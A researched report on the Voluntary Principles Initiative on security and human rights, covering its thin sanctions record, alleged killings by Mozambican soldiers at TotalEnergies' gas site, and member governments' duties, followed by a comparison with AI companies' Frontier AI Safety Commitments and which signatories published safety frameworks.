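In 2007, a trade report carried by 3BL Media said that companies would "face disciplinary action if they have underperformed". Disagreement over the participation criteria brought the Plenary to "crisis, even paralysis" from 2007 to 2009, Freeman recalls in *On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections on the path* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021). The members did not adopt Governance Rules until an extraordinary Plenary in Ottawa in September 2011.

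The public summaries of that meeting and of the March 2012 Plenary announce new members but no suspensions or expulsions. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's Activities Report for 2025/26 also names new members and observers but no departures, although three companies disappeared from the list around that time. The Initiative evidently announces arrivals but not departures, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has never expelled anyone.

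Other members could not easily make a suspension public. A government might want to mention one in its annual report, but the 2024 rules forbid members to publish confidential information about another member without that member's consent, and a suspended company would have little reason to consent.

#### Missed reports

Missed reports are the most common visible failing. About 50 of the current full members would have owed a report on 2024. Even allowing for late reports, the Initiative seems to have received well under that number, so several members should have been candidates for inactive status.

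The Board may have written to these members and given them time, as the rules allow. It may also have decided that a missed report was not worth a Plenary vote. Governments, whose own record of public reporting is poor, could have blocked a suspension.

Global Rights may have lapsed in this way. It appears as a participant on an undated US Department of State list from about 2012, but an NGO of the same name is now an Engaged member, on probation like any newcomer. It seems to have lost or given up its full membership at some point and applied again. The public lists don't show whether it resigned or was dropped because it stopped reporting.

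#### Deaths near members' sites

No sanction is known to have followed a killing either. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Voluntary Principles Implementation Efforts During 2012* includes a case from Peru, where public security forces killed five civilians in July 2012 during protests over a company's project. The company had already reported a non-fatal shooting by police there in November 2011. It asked the interior minister to complete an investigation into each incident and publish the results.

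The summary does not name the company, but the details match the protests against Newmont's planned Conga mine. Newmont is still a full member. AngloGold Ashanti is also still a full member after soldiers killed nine people at its Obuasi mine in 2025.

These cases do not prove that the members were too lenient. Police or soldiers fired the shots, and the company in Peru said it had pressed for an investigation, as recommended in the Principles. The members may have questioned both companies at length in closed meetings, but a relative of one of the dead could not find out whether the Initiative had considered a sanction.

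#### Reasons for the lack of known expulsions

Several things could explain why no expulsion is known. Most members may have done enough to avoid one, and the Board may have persuaded others to improve. A company in serious trouble could have resigned before a vote. Members may also have wanted to expel someone but failed to get three quarters of the companies to agree. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, though the missed reports make it hard to believe that every member met its obligations.

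The Initiative could settle some of this by publishing the number of members it has suspended or expelled each year, with a one-line reason for each. The UN Global Compact, which asks companies and other organisations to follow ten principles of responsible conduct, goes further by publishing names. Its page for one American NGO gives the status as "Delisted" and the reason as "Expelled due to failure to communicate progress". This shows readers that the NGO was expelled for missing reports rather than for an abuse.

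## Mozambique: a gas project whose company and host government are both members

In 2021, Mozambican soldiers allegedly locked civilians in shipping containers at the gate of a TotalEnergies gas site, tortured them and killed most of them. TotalEnergies was already a full member of the Initiative and now sits on its Board. Mozambique became an Engaged member in May 2024, four months before the allegations became public. No court has yet ruled on them.

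### The project and the insurgency

Mozambique LNG is a $20 billion project to extract natural gas off the coast of Cabo Delgado, the country's northernmost province, and liquefy it on the Afungi peninsula for export. TotalEnergies took over the project in 2019. It runs the site and is the largest shareholder, with 26.5%, according to Seneweb. The Mozambican state, whose soldiers guard the site, owns 15%, according to an article by the French broadcaster RFI that allAfrica republished.

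An Islamist group known locally as Al-Shabaab has fought the government in Cabo Delgado since October 2017. On 24 March 2021 it attacked Palma, a town near the site. *Human rights violations by Mozambican security forces in Cabo Delgado* (2025), a study by the Dutch research institute Clingendael for the Dutch finance ministry, reports that TotalEnergies evacuated more than 3,000 people by the end of the month and withdrew from the site in April. It also reports that between 25,000 and 30,000 civilians gathered just outside the site and in a nearby village, many because they expected the soldiers to protect them.

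The project stood still for almost five years. TotalEnergies restarted it on 29 January 2026, according to Byansi (2026).

### Bonuses for good conduct

In 2020 TotalEnergies and the government signed a memorandum creating the Joint Task Force, a unit of about 700 soldiers, commandos and paramilitary police, to guard the site. The project gave the unit housing, food, equipment and human rights training. It also paid each member a bonus on condition that he respected human rights standards.

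The details of the arrangement are not public, so it is unclear whether the condition named the Voluntary Principles. Vandome and Vines (2021), in *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, write that several companies had included the Principles in their memorandums with the government, so TotalEnergies may have done the same.

According to Clingendael, the project passed reports of abuse to the unit's commanders, or to the ministry if necessary. If they confirmed the abuse, TotalEnergies stopped the bonuses of the soldiers involved and asked for their removal from the site. It also stopped the bonuses of everyone else at the same outpost. That gave soldiers a reason to restrain each other, but also to keep quiet about a comrade's abuse. The victim or their family usually received a bag of rice and some cooking oil.

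A case from the town of Palma shows how the system could work. A woman there said a soldier assaulted her after refusing to pay for alcohol she had sold him. According to an internal TotalEnergies report described in *Unpublished UN Report Implicates Workers on TotalEnergies-led Project in Sexual Exploitation* (Abreu, 2026), the project arranged medical care for her and suspended the soldier's bonus before his removal. But she also said the soldier threatened to kill her when she went to the police.

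In 2021 the project suspended payments to the task force over what TotalEnergies calls "abuse against two fishermen", according to allAfrica. SourceMaterial's *Don’t look back or we’ll shoot* reports that two fishermen died after severe beatings, and that witnesses and internal company documents implicate the task force. It is unclear whether these are the same two men.

TotalEnergies later commissioned a report on the area from Jean-Christophe Rufin, a former French diplomat and humanitarian worker. In the 2023 report, Rufin doubted that the bonus could deter abuses and warned that paying soldiers directly made the project's owners responsible for what those soldiers did. He recommended that the project cut its direct links with the army.

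The project signed a new agreement with the government that October. Sources told the news service Zitamar that the companies would now pay the government a subsidy instead of paying soldiers bonuses. The soldiers also had to move away from the main camp. These changes make it harder to accuse the companies of complicity, but they probably also mean the companies can no longer stop an abusive soldier's bonus. The advice that protected TotalEnergies legally also reduced its influence over public forces, which the Principles ask companies to use.

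### The container allegations

In September 2024, a Politico investigation, *‘All must be beheaded’* (Perry, 2024), reported that villagers fleeing the fighting had asked soldiers near the site for protection. The soldiers accused them of belonging to the insurgency and separated 180 to 250 men from the women and children. They held the men for three months in shipping containers on either side of the site's entrance, beating, starving and suffocating them, and only 26 survived.

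Perry relied on accounts from 12 survivors and a worker who witnessed the events from inside the site, and on a door-to-door survey of the affected villages. TotalEnergies' *Politico’s questions 14/08/2024* (2024) reproduces the list of questions to the company in which he described this evidence. His figures imply between 154 and 224 deaths, a wide range because nobody seems to know exactly how many men the soldiers locked up.

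Clingendael's researchers checked the story separately with four local sources who knew about the events and had no connection to Politico's investigation or to each other. They concluded that Mozambican forces had detained and abused a large number of civilians in front of the site. They did not try to verify the details or assess the project's responsibility. The headline of Perry's *Dutch report confirms massacre at TotalEnergies’ Mozambique gas project* (2025) therefore goes too far, because Clingendael's study strongly supports the account of detention and abuse but does not establish how many men died.

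Other evidence makes killings by soldiers more plausible. Residents of the village of Senga named 13 people who had gone missing after encounters with the military. In a survey of 60 households in the village of Monjane, 57% said a member of the household had been killed, though they blamed both the insurgents and the army.

#### Which soldiers

TotalEnergies' responsibility depends partly on whether the men at the gate belonged to the task force it supported. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin, alleges that they included task force members. The unit's commander said his mission was to protect "the project of Total", according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but soldiers outside the task force could have had the same mission. *ALL MUST BE BEHEADED*, World Energy Data's repost of Perry's article, reports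 that the Mozambican defence ministry refused to comment on the killings or to say whether the commandos were part of the task force.

#### TotalEnergies' reply

TotalEnergies "firmly rejects" the accusations. It told the journalists Abreu worked with that neither it nor Mozambique LNG had received any information about such events at the time. After Politico contacted TotalEnergies in 2024, the company asked Mozambique LNG to check whether it knew of the events, and urged the Mozambican authorities to investigate.

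TotalEnergies may well not have known. It had withdrawn most of its staff, the communications network often failed, and the local court and prosecutor's office had closed. Residents told Clingendael that anyone who complained about a detained relative risked arrest. But these conditions make the lack of reports poor evidence that nothing happened. TotalEnergies had also supported the force that many residents feared.

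#### Newer allegations

In June 2026 Abreu reported on an unpublished study by a UN agency, based on interviews in early 2024 with more than 100 people. Some accused soldiers of rape, and others said that men working for the gas project had promised women jobs in exchange for sex. Two women told the journalists that workers from ISCO, the private security firm at the site, had made such offers or demanded money for a job.

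TotalEnergies said that Mozambique LNG was not aware of the allegations and had found no such report in its grievance system. A UN spokesperson said that insecurity had kept the study from reaching the standard for publication, so it warrants some caution. If the claims about ISCO are true, they would be harder for the company to answer than claims about soldiers, because the project hired ISCO in 2024 and the Principles set much higher expectations for a company when it chooses the guards itself.

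### Criminal complaints and lenders

In November 2025 ECCHR announced a criminal complaint against TotalEnergies to France's anti-terrorism prosecutor, who also handles war crimes (*TotalEnergies faces criminal complaint for complicity in war crimes*, 2025). ECCHR accuses the company of complicity in war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance because it financed and supplied the task force. Prosecutors were still examining the complaint in early December 2026, according to Martial's article on an activist website (*Mozambique : TotalEnergies doit faire cesser les violences contre les femmes*, 2026).

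The table also includes two separate cases about the insurgents' attack on Palma. Details of the inquest come from Skai.gr's *TotalEnergies* (2026).

| Case | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| ECCHR's complaint in Paris, November 2025 | Alleged complicity in the soldiers' crimes | Prosecutors were still examining it in December 2026 |
| Survivors' and relatives' complaint in Nanterre, 2023 | Alleged manslaughter and failure to help people during the attack on Palma | Prosecutors opened a preliminary investigation in March 2025 |
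| Inquest in Winchester, England | Death of Philip Mawer, a British contractor, in the attack | By late September 2026 the coroner had found that an unknown attacker killed him, and had accepted that TotalEnergies' subsidiary had no legal duty to protect him |

Sources differ on whether Mozambique has investigated. ECCHR wrote in 2025 that Politico's article had prompted the Mozambican authorities to investigate. In June 2026 allAfrica carried an RFI report that they had not opened an investigation into "the events in Palma". Both could be right if RFI meant only the violence in the town itself.

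Two public lenders, UK Export Finance and the Dutch state, also looked into the allegations. In December 2025 the British government ended its support for the project, citing increased risks. NGOs have urged other lenders to withdraw, and in March 2026 they appealed against the US export credit bank's support, according to Global Trade Review.

### Mozambique in the Initiative

The Mozambican government first considered joining in 2015. When Vandome and Vines recommended membership in 2021, they argued that companies could not solve the problem alone. The army often moves soldiers around, so human rights training for the unit at one gas site does little for the rest of the country, and only the government can train the whole army.

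As an Engaged member, Mozambique must draw up a national action plan on security and human rights. The Voluntary Principles Initiative reports that the government reaffirmed this commitment when its delegation visited Mozambique in December 2025. The Centro para Democracia e Direitos Humanos (CDD), a Mozambican NGO member, organised the visit with DCAF, a Geneva-based observer organisation. Officials from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Switzerland took part, along with three other NGO members and the Secretariat.

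The delegates attended meetings in the capital, Maputo, and in Pemba, the capital of Cabo Delgado, where they met the provincial governor, the National Human Rights Commission and local organisations. Pemba is several hundred kilometres south of the villages where the survivors lived. The mission took place a month after ECCHR filed its complaint and Clingendael published its study. The Initiative's account of the mission in its activities report does not mention the containers, though the delegates may have raised them privately.

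#### In-country working groups

CDD also supports two in-country working groups, in Maputo and Pemba, where companies, officials and NGOs discuss security risks and try to find solutions together. Mozambique already had a working group in 2021, in which the government took part.

The Initiative has similar groups in several other countries and has helped fund some of them since 2019. Their work is mostly training, research and discussion. The group in Ghana, for example, trained 21 guards for a government programme to protect rivers from illegal gold mining. The group in Peru helped the new group in Chile develop a survey of what its members needed to learn.

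A working group in Pemba could help in ways that a Board in another country could not. For example, it could ask the navy to keep taking local people on patrols near the gas site. According to Clingendael, the navy began doing this in 2024, and it helped patrols tell fishermen from insurgents. Some residents say the military has become reluctant to continue because witnesses make extortion harder. The working group seems much less suited to investigating a mass killing, since witnesses might have to speak in front of officials and the company.

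### How the Board could handle the case

If an independent inquiry proved that soldiers had killed the men in the containers, the Board would have to consider TotalEnergies and Mozambique separately under the Compliance Review Process.

#### Mozambique

Non-implementation would be the most obvious ground for ending Mozambique's membership, because the government commands the army. But the alleged killings date from almost three years before Mozambique joined, and the process has no rule on conduct before membership. The government's conduct since May 2024 would be a safer basis. If it had refused to investigate or had protected the killers, the Board could treat that as serious unwillingness to apply the Principles.

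#### TotalEnergies

The case against TotalEnergies would depend on what the company knew about the soldiers and how it responded. ECCHR says that internal documents describe violence by Mozambican forces against civilians from May 2020, and that TotalEnergies continued to support the task force anyway. TotalEnergies could answer that it trained the soldiers, made their bonuses conditional and stopped payments after abuses. On that evidence, the Board could reasonably decide either way.

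The case would be much stronger if company staff had known about the containers in 2021 and failed to report them. If TotalEnergies had then knowingly given the Voluntary Principles Initiative false information, that would be a separate ground for termination. The Board doesn't need a conviction, but a French conviction for complicity would make the disrepute ground the simplest to use, because the Initiative gives violations of the law as an example of it.

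#### Who would vote

TotalEnergies holds one of the twelve Board votes. If it stood aside, two of the other three companies on the Board could block a recommendation to end its membership. One of those three is ExxonMobil, which Vandome and Vines list among the major companies present in Mozambique.

The United States also has a seat on the Board, and its export credit bank supports the project. If that support counted as a relevant financial relationship, the US would have to stand aside too. That would leave ten votes, of which a recommendation would need eight if the threshold did not change.

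Even if the Board agreed, the Plenary would still have to vote. Mozambique, as an Engaged member, could not take part, and France, the company's home country, is not a member.

The Board would also have trouble investigating the case credibly. Clingendael concluded that people would come forward only if an inquiry had local expertise and was fully independent of the gas project and the government. TotalEnergies has a seat on the Board, and the government is a member of the Initiative. The Board would therefore need to appoint an outsider, as Newmont did with Gino Costa in Peru, and withhold witnesses' names from the company and the government.

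### Access and legitimacy

The best argument for keeping both members is that the Initiative can talk to people its critics cannot easily reach. ECCHR can ask for a prosecution, but it cannot change how the army trains its recruits. An expelled government would not have to write an action plan or receive a delegation. An expelled company could keep working with the same soldiers, and fewer NGOs would be able to question it.

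So far there is little evidence that this access has changed the soldiers' behaviour. Clingendael found that abuses around the site had become much rarer, but it mainly credits the Rwandan troops who arrived in July 2021. The improvement began well before Mozambique joined the Initiative. Serious abuses continued further south, where Mozambican soldiers more often operated without the Rwandans.

Membership can also help a government's reputation before it has changed anything. Vandome and Vines thought joining would support Mozambique's diplomatic and commercial aims, including winning a seat on the UN Security Council. They warned that membership would not be enough without a free press and open civic space. Forbidden Stories' *Mozambique Exposed* reports that attackers have since abducted or killed dozens of opposition members and journalists. Ibraimo Mbaruco, a radio journalist from Palma,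 has been missing since 2020, when he told colleagues that soldiers had surrounded him. The authorities closed the investigation without finding out what happened to him.

Full membership would be worth more to the government than Engaged status, so the members could require Mozambique to allow an independent inquiry into the containers before they give it a vote.

### How the information came out

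Journalists found the survivors, and public financiers supplied much of the written evidence. ECCHR and its partners obtained internal TotalEnergies documents through freedom of information requests to public financiers in Italy and the Netherlands. The Dutch finance ministry also commissioned and published Clingendael's study. TotalEnergies was a member of the Initiative throughout, but outsiders learned what its security staff had recorded because the project sought public money.

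Courts have added less to what is known about the containers, because French prosecutors have not yet brought a case. A court hearing can put evidence before the public, as the Winchester inquest did. Witnesses and lawyers there alleged that TotalEnergies had refused fuel to helicopters evacuating civilians from Palma. The coroner did not find that the company's decisions had affected the rescue efforts, but the public could compare the evidence with his conclusion.

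TotalEnergies disclosed some material, including Rufin's report and Politico's questions. Other members may have seen more in its confidential reports or questioned the company in closed sessions. The Initiative has named the delegates who went to Mozambique and some of the officials they met. It could also disclose whether the delegates asked about the containers, without identifying any witness.

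## Governments as members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the Netherlands

Governments join the Initiative on easier terms than companies do. A company has to make progress on its plan before it can vote, while a government only needs the Board to approve its plan. Governments then have the same ten duties as companies, but the wording makes those duties much harder for governments to breach.

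### How a government joins

Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Framework for the Admission of New Governments* (2021), a government applies with a letter of intent. The letter may explain why the government wants to join, which ministry will be in charge and which state bodies guard mines and oil sites. To meet the only entry criterion, the government must commit to implementing the Principles, or helping to implement them, and to following the Initiative's rules. The Board considers whether it has the capacity to do so. Applicant companies have to describe how they handled earlier security problems, but governments are not asked to account for past abuses by their army or police.

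An Engaged government should submit a national action plan within 18 months, or 24 at most, though Mozambique was still Engaged after 29 months. While drafting the plan, the government should update the Board every quarter. The plan must contain objectives, activities and a timetable, and it "might also" describe how the government investigates and prosecutes abuses. A government could therefore submit a plan of training courses and round tables that leaves out prosecutions.

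Once the Board approves the plan, the government becomes a full member. The Board sets a timetable for progress reports only after that, and it may send a group of members to the country to assess progress. By this point the members have much less power over the government. The Board can remove an Engaged government after consulting the Plenary, but removing a full member takes a Plenary vote.

The United States and the United Kingdom never had to meet the entry criterion. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rules give founders full membership automatically.

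### What a government owes

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Guidance on Certain Roles and Responsibilities of Governments* (2019) explains what implementing the Principles could mean for a government. When a government's forces guard a company's site, it should help the company avoid using soldiers or police credibly implicated in abuses. It should also let companies include the Principles in their agreements with public forces.

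Under the guidance, governments should take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate and punish abuses by "third parties" in their territory. The guidance counts public security forces among these third parties, even though a state is directly responsible for its own soldiers. Governments should also ensure that victims of company-related abuses have access to an effective remedy, but only within their own territory or jurisdiction, so the British government would have little obligation if guards injured a villager at a British company's mine in Africa.

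The guidance describes ways governments "may contribute" to meeting their responsibilities, so a government that ignored parts of it would not clearly be in breach.

#### Complaints

Unlike companies and NGOs, governments do not have to offer their own complaints process. They only have to tell people where else they can complain, for example to an OECD National Contact Point. The Norwegian government's *Report 2020. Norway* argues that any serious breach of the Principles would probably also breach the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. A contact point could therefore take up many complaints about a company's security, but it would be much less useful to someone complaining about the soldiers themselves.

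#### Reports and reviews

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Government Pillar Reporting Guidelines* (2023) have twelve headings, the last of which is optional. A government describes its laws, its work with companies and its efforts to prevent and punish abuses. It also has to say when it last gave a review presentation, what points other members raised and how it responded. The guidelines have no heading for the number of people a government's forces killed or injured near members' sites.

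The Board of the Voluntary Principles Initiative approved the *Government Pillar Accountability Framework* in December 2025. Under the framework, a government assesses its own performance and presents the results "when requested". Like companies, it may edit its annual report before publication.

#### Fees

According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPI Membership Fees* (2024), a government in the OECD paid $27,000 that year, the same as a company with 3,000 or more employees. Governments outside the OECD paid nothing. The Initiative also exempts OECD members eligible for development aid, such as Colombia. That leaves five current government members paying: Australia, Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the 2024 rate, they would contribute $135,000 in total.

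### The United Kingdom's report on 2024

The UK government's *2024 UK annual report on the Voluntary Principles* (2025) is mostly about diplomacy and grants. In September 2024 the British embassy in Chile hosted the launch of a working group on security around mines. In Colombia, the UK helped fund a trial at a Frontera Energy site, where oil companies, an army division, civil authorities and the national human rights institution worked together to reduce risks. The UK also funded research on private security in East Africa that included interviews with 2,972 guards and officers. The research linked poor working conditions to a higher risk of abuses by guards.

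Most of the results are counts of people or events. For example, 260 people attended meetings and workshops on private security in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and more than 240 received training on the Principles in Nigeria. The UK reports that the Colombian trial produced a willingness to use less force in social conflicts, but gives no figures on the use of force.

The most promising result is that the East African Crude Oil Pipeline's tenders for guards now refer to membership of the International Code of Conduct Association and certification to an international security standard. This gives guard firms a commercial reason to take notice of both. But the UK does not show that its funding caused the change.

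#### What the UK left to companies

The UK government says it expects British businesses to respect human rights and supports "voluntary due diligence approaches". It argues that states have no general duty to regulate what their companies do abroad, but accepts that the UK may choose to do so. A British mining company therefore largely decides for itself whether and how to check the soldiers guarding its mine, beyond what existing laws require. The UK does not report how many British companies make such checks or name any that fell short.

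In its report for 2020, the Norwegian government said that a committee it had appointed considered mandatory legislation necessary, and that a bill on responsible business conduct had gone to parliament.

The UK also had financial leverage that its report does not discuss. In 2024 its export credit agency had not yet ended its support for TotalEnergies' gas project in Mozambique. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Shaping business behaviour. Leading by example* suggests that governments could require companies to commit to the Principles in return for export credit. Such a condition would probably influence a company more than a workshop at an embassy.

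The public report also omits the date of the UK's last review presentation and the questions other members asked, both of which the guidelines require it to include. The version that members received may include them.

### The United States since 2025

The United States was still a full member in October 2026, with a seat on the Board. The U.S. government's *2022 VPI Annual Report* (2023) names the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor as the lead on the Initiative. The government wrote in its *2023 Annual Report of the Government of the United States of America* (2024) that it aspired to "set the standard for excellence" among member governments. No later US report appears to be public, so it is unclear how the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, sees the Initiative.

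The administration began a broad reorganisation of the State Department in early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Voluntary Principles Initiative still lists the human rights bureau as the holder of the US Board seat but names no representative, while it names at least one for each of the other eleven Board members. This could mean the post is vacant or just that the listing is out of date.

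US officials have continued to take part in some of the work. Two of them joined the Initiative's mission to Mozambique in December 2025.

#### PAX's warning

PAX, the Dutch peace organisation that voted against OMV, is much more worried. It wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that the United States "has set aside the global governance agenda" that the Principles exemplify. It added that member governments no longer agree about the international human rights system, and that most are cutting support for peace and human rights work. It asked what the Initiative would do if a member government targeted human rights defenders, or if a host government targeted an NGO member and the companies failed to respond.

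PAX gives no examples of what the United States has done, but Human Rights Watch, another NGO member, provides some support for PAX's view. Its *US rights report mixes facts, deception, political spin* (2025) criticises the State Department's latest country reports on human rights for leaving out several subjects that earlier editions had covered, including freedom of peaceful assembly and government corruption. It also accuses the administration of misrepresenting the records of some abusive governments.

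These omissions could affect how companies apply the Principles, because the US reports are an obvious place to check the record of a country's police or army. Many of the shootings near members' sites happened during protests. A security manager who relied on the new reports could miss a pattern of police violence against protesters, though other sources would still cover it.

The evidence therefore supports PAX's charge more strongly against US human rights policy than against US conduct inside the Initiative. A government can send officials on missions while weakening the wider system the Principles rely on.

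### The new legal seat

The Board approved the move to the United States at the end of 2024, so it was not a response to anything the new administration did in office. The published reasons are administrative. The move cuts costs and makes it simpler to register Board members. In April 2026 the Voluntary Principles Initiative reported that it was applying for charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The staff do not seem to have moved, since most of their listed phone numbers have an Ottawa area code.

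The US tax authority decides whether to grant this status and can later revoke it. The United States will therefore be a member of the Initiative, a member of its Board and the state whose law governs it, a position similar to that of the Netherlands while it was a member. This role does not give the State Department extra votes, and a dispute with one member government is not a legal ground for refusing charitable status. But members that already worry about US policy might be more cautious about confronting the government of the country where the Initiative is registered.

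The move could also affect confidentiality, because a US seat could make it easier for people suing in American courts to demand documents from the Initiative itself. That might help victims of abuse, but it could also make companies less candid in their reviews.

### Norway and the Netherlands

The introduction to the Principles, reproduced in the 2024 Governance Rules, names Norway and the Netherlands alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. It describes the dialogue that produced the Principles, so it does not show that Norway or the Netherlands was still a member in 2024. Neither is on the Voluntary Principles Initiative's October 2026 member list. Public sources do not appear to record when or why they left.

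Norway was still a member for at least part of 2020. In its report for that year, the government wrote that it had reconfirmed its commitment in August 2019. It admitted to a "modest level of current engagement" but called the Principles a success and wanted industries beyond oil and mining to use them. Nothing in the report suggests it planned to leave.

Two Norwegian companies, Equinor and Hydro, are missing too. In a report dated 30 April 2025, Equinor (2025) described itself as a member since 2002. The Norwegian government counted Hydro as a member in 2020, so the 2007 merger of Hydro's oil and gas business into Statoil cannot explain its absence. Since 2006, companies have not needed their home government to be a member, so Norway's departure would not have forced either company out.

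### Could the Initiative discipline a government?

On paper, yes. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's Compliance Review Process applies to governments as well as to companies and NGOs.

The easiest case to prove against a member government would be an administrative one, such as that it had stopped filing reports or paying fees. A case based on conduct would be harder to prove, especially against a government like the United States, whose main duty is to help others implement the Principles. If a member government jailed human rights defenders, as PAX fears, the Board could use the disrepute ground.

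#### The votes

The other governments could then block the expulsion of an accused government, even if every company and NGO in the Initiative voted for it. Suppose the Plenary voted on expelling the United States under the 75% rule, with all nine full government members present. If the United States did not vote but still counted as present, seven of the other eight governments would have to vote for expulsion, so any two could block it. If it counted as absent, six votes would be enough.

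The case would also have to pass the Board, where Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom hold the other government seats. At least two of the three would have to support the recommendation. Trade and security relations with the United States matter far more to all three than the Initiative does.

Government grants could complicate a vote to expel the United Kingdom. Two NGO members, Mozambique's Centro para Democracia e Direitos Humanos and the African Law Foundation, worked on projects that the UK helped fund in 2024. They might have to recuse themselves, and if recused members counted as present, expulsion would be harder.

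Membership fees give governments less influence than their embassies do. If the United States left, the Initiative would lose about as much in fees as if one large mining company left. Losing the help of American embassies would matter more, because they can raise security problems with host governments that would not listen to an NGO.

#### Reviews of a government's own conduct

Governments present implementation reviews, as other members do, but no public record shows that members have reviewed a government over abuses by its own police or soldiers. The Initiative describes the mission to Mozambique as an effort to strengthen engagement, not as a review.

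Ghana would be an obvious candidate for an early review, because it is a full member and its soldiers killed nine people at AngloGold Ashanti's Obuasi mine in 2025. The Ghanaian government could answer questions that the company could not, such as what orders the soldiers had and what the official investigation found. People in Obuasi cannot find out whether the Board has asked for such a review.

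## Frontier AI pledges: who signs, who reports and what happens after a breach

Developers of the most capable AI systems have also made voluntary pledges to governments. The most important is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by February 2025. Twenty companies have signed, but only twelve had clearly kept that promise by the end of 2025. No government is known to have penalised any of the others under the pledge.

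### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. The first 16 signatories included companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, which the British government called "a world first" in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more joined later, and the British government last added names to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

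An archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks, by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before it deploys them;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them;
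3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources within the company;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
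8. explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework.

The fourth promise is the strongest, since it could require a company to abandon a model it had spent a great deal of money on. The eighth is much weaker, because a company could keep it by writing that no outsiders are involved.

#### The role of governments

The two host governments announced the commitments but made no promises in them, whereas governments in the Voluntary Principles Initiative have their own duties, though these are loosely worded.

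The text gives a small role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. A company should, only "as appropriate", consider its home government's evaluations and seek its input on thresholds. It should also share with trusted actors, which may include that government, the details it cannot publish. The South Korean government is the home government of Naver and Samsung. The UK government is not the home government of any of the 20 companies, so it has no particular role under the commitments it announced.

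#### Who could sign

The text contains no entry test. Companies did not have to describe past incidents, show that they could carry out the commitments, or be building a frontier model, which the text defines as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

Although the pledge was open to them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which grades nine leading developers with seven outside experts.

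### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the companies' progress. The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
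| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies as having broken the promise, and IBM and Samsung must be among them. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

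Companies that missed the deadline did not rush to publish afterwards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and the number was still twelve in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

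At least one of the twelve, xAI, was late with a finished version. The March 2025 edition of METR's review links to an xAI draft dated 20 February, after the Paris summit, and the Future of Life Institute cites a version dated 20 August.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check. It is harder to tell whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised in Seoul.

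METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's was the only one with neither, although Cohere had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Three frameworks, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, had no thresholds based on what a model can do. That is less clearly a breach, because the commitments also allow thresholds based on other factors, such as estimates of risk.

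*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing new methods.

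These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power is also demanding, but the Seoul commitments themselves state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken its promise.

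### Who checks, and who can change the promise

The commitments include no provision for checking whether companies follow their frameworks. An earlier pledge had already shown why such checks matter. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

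By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had gone further than the text requires by committing to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Otherwise, readers depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", but for Anthropic, at least, this is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

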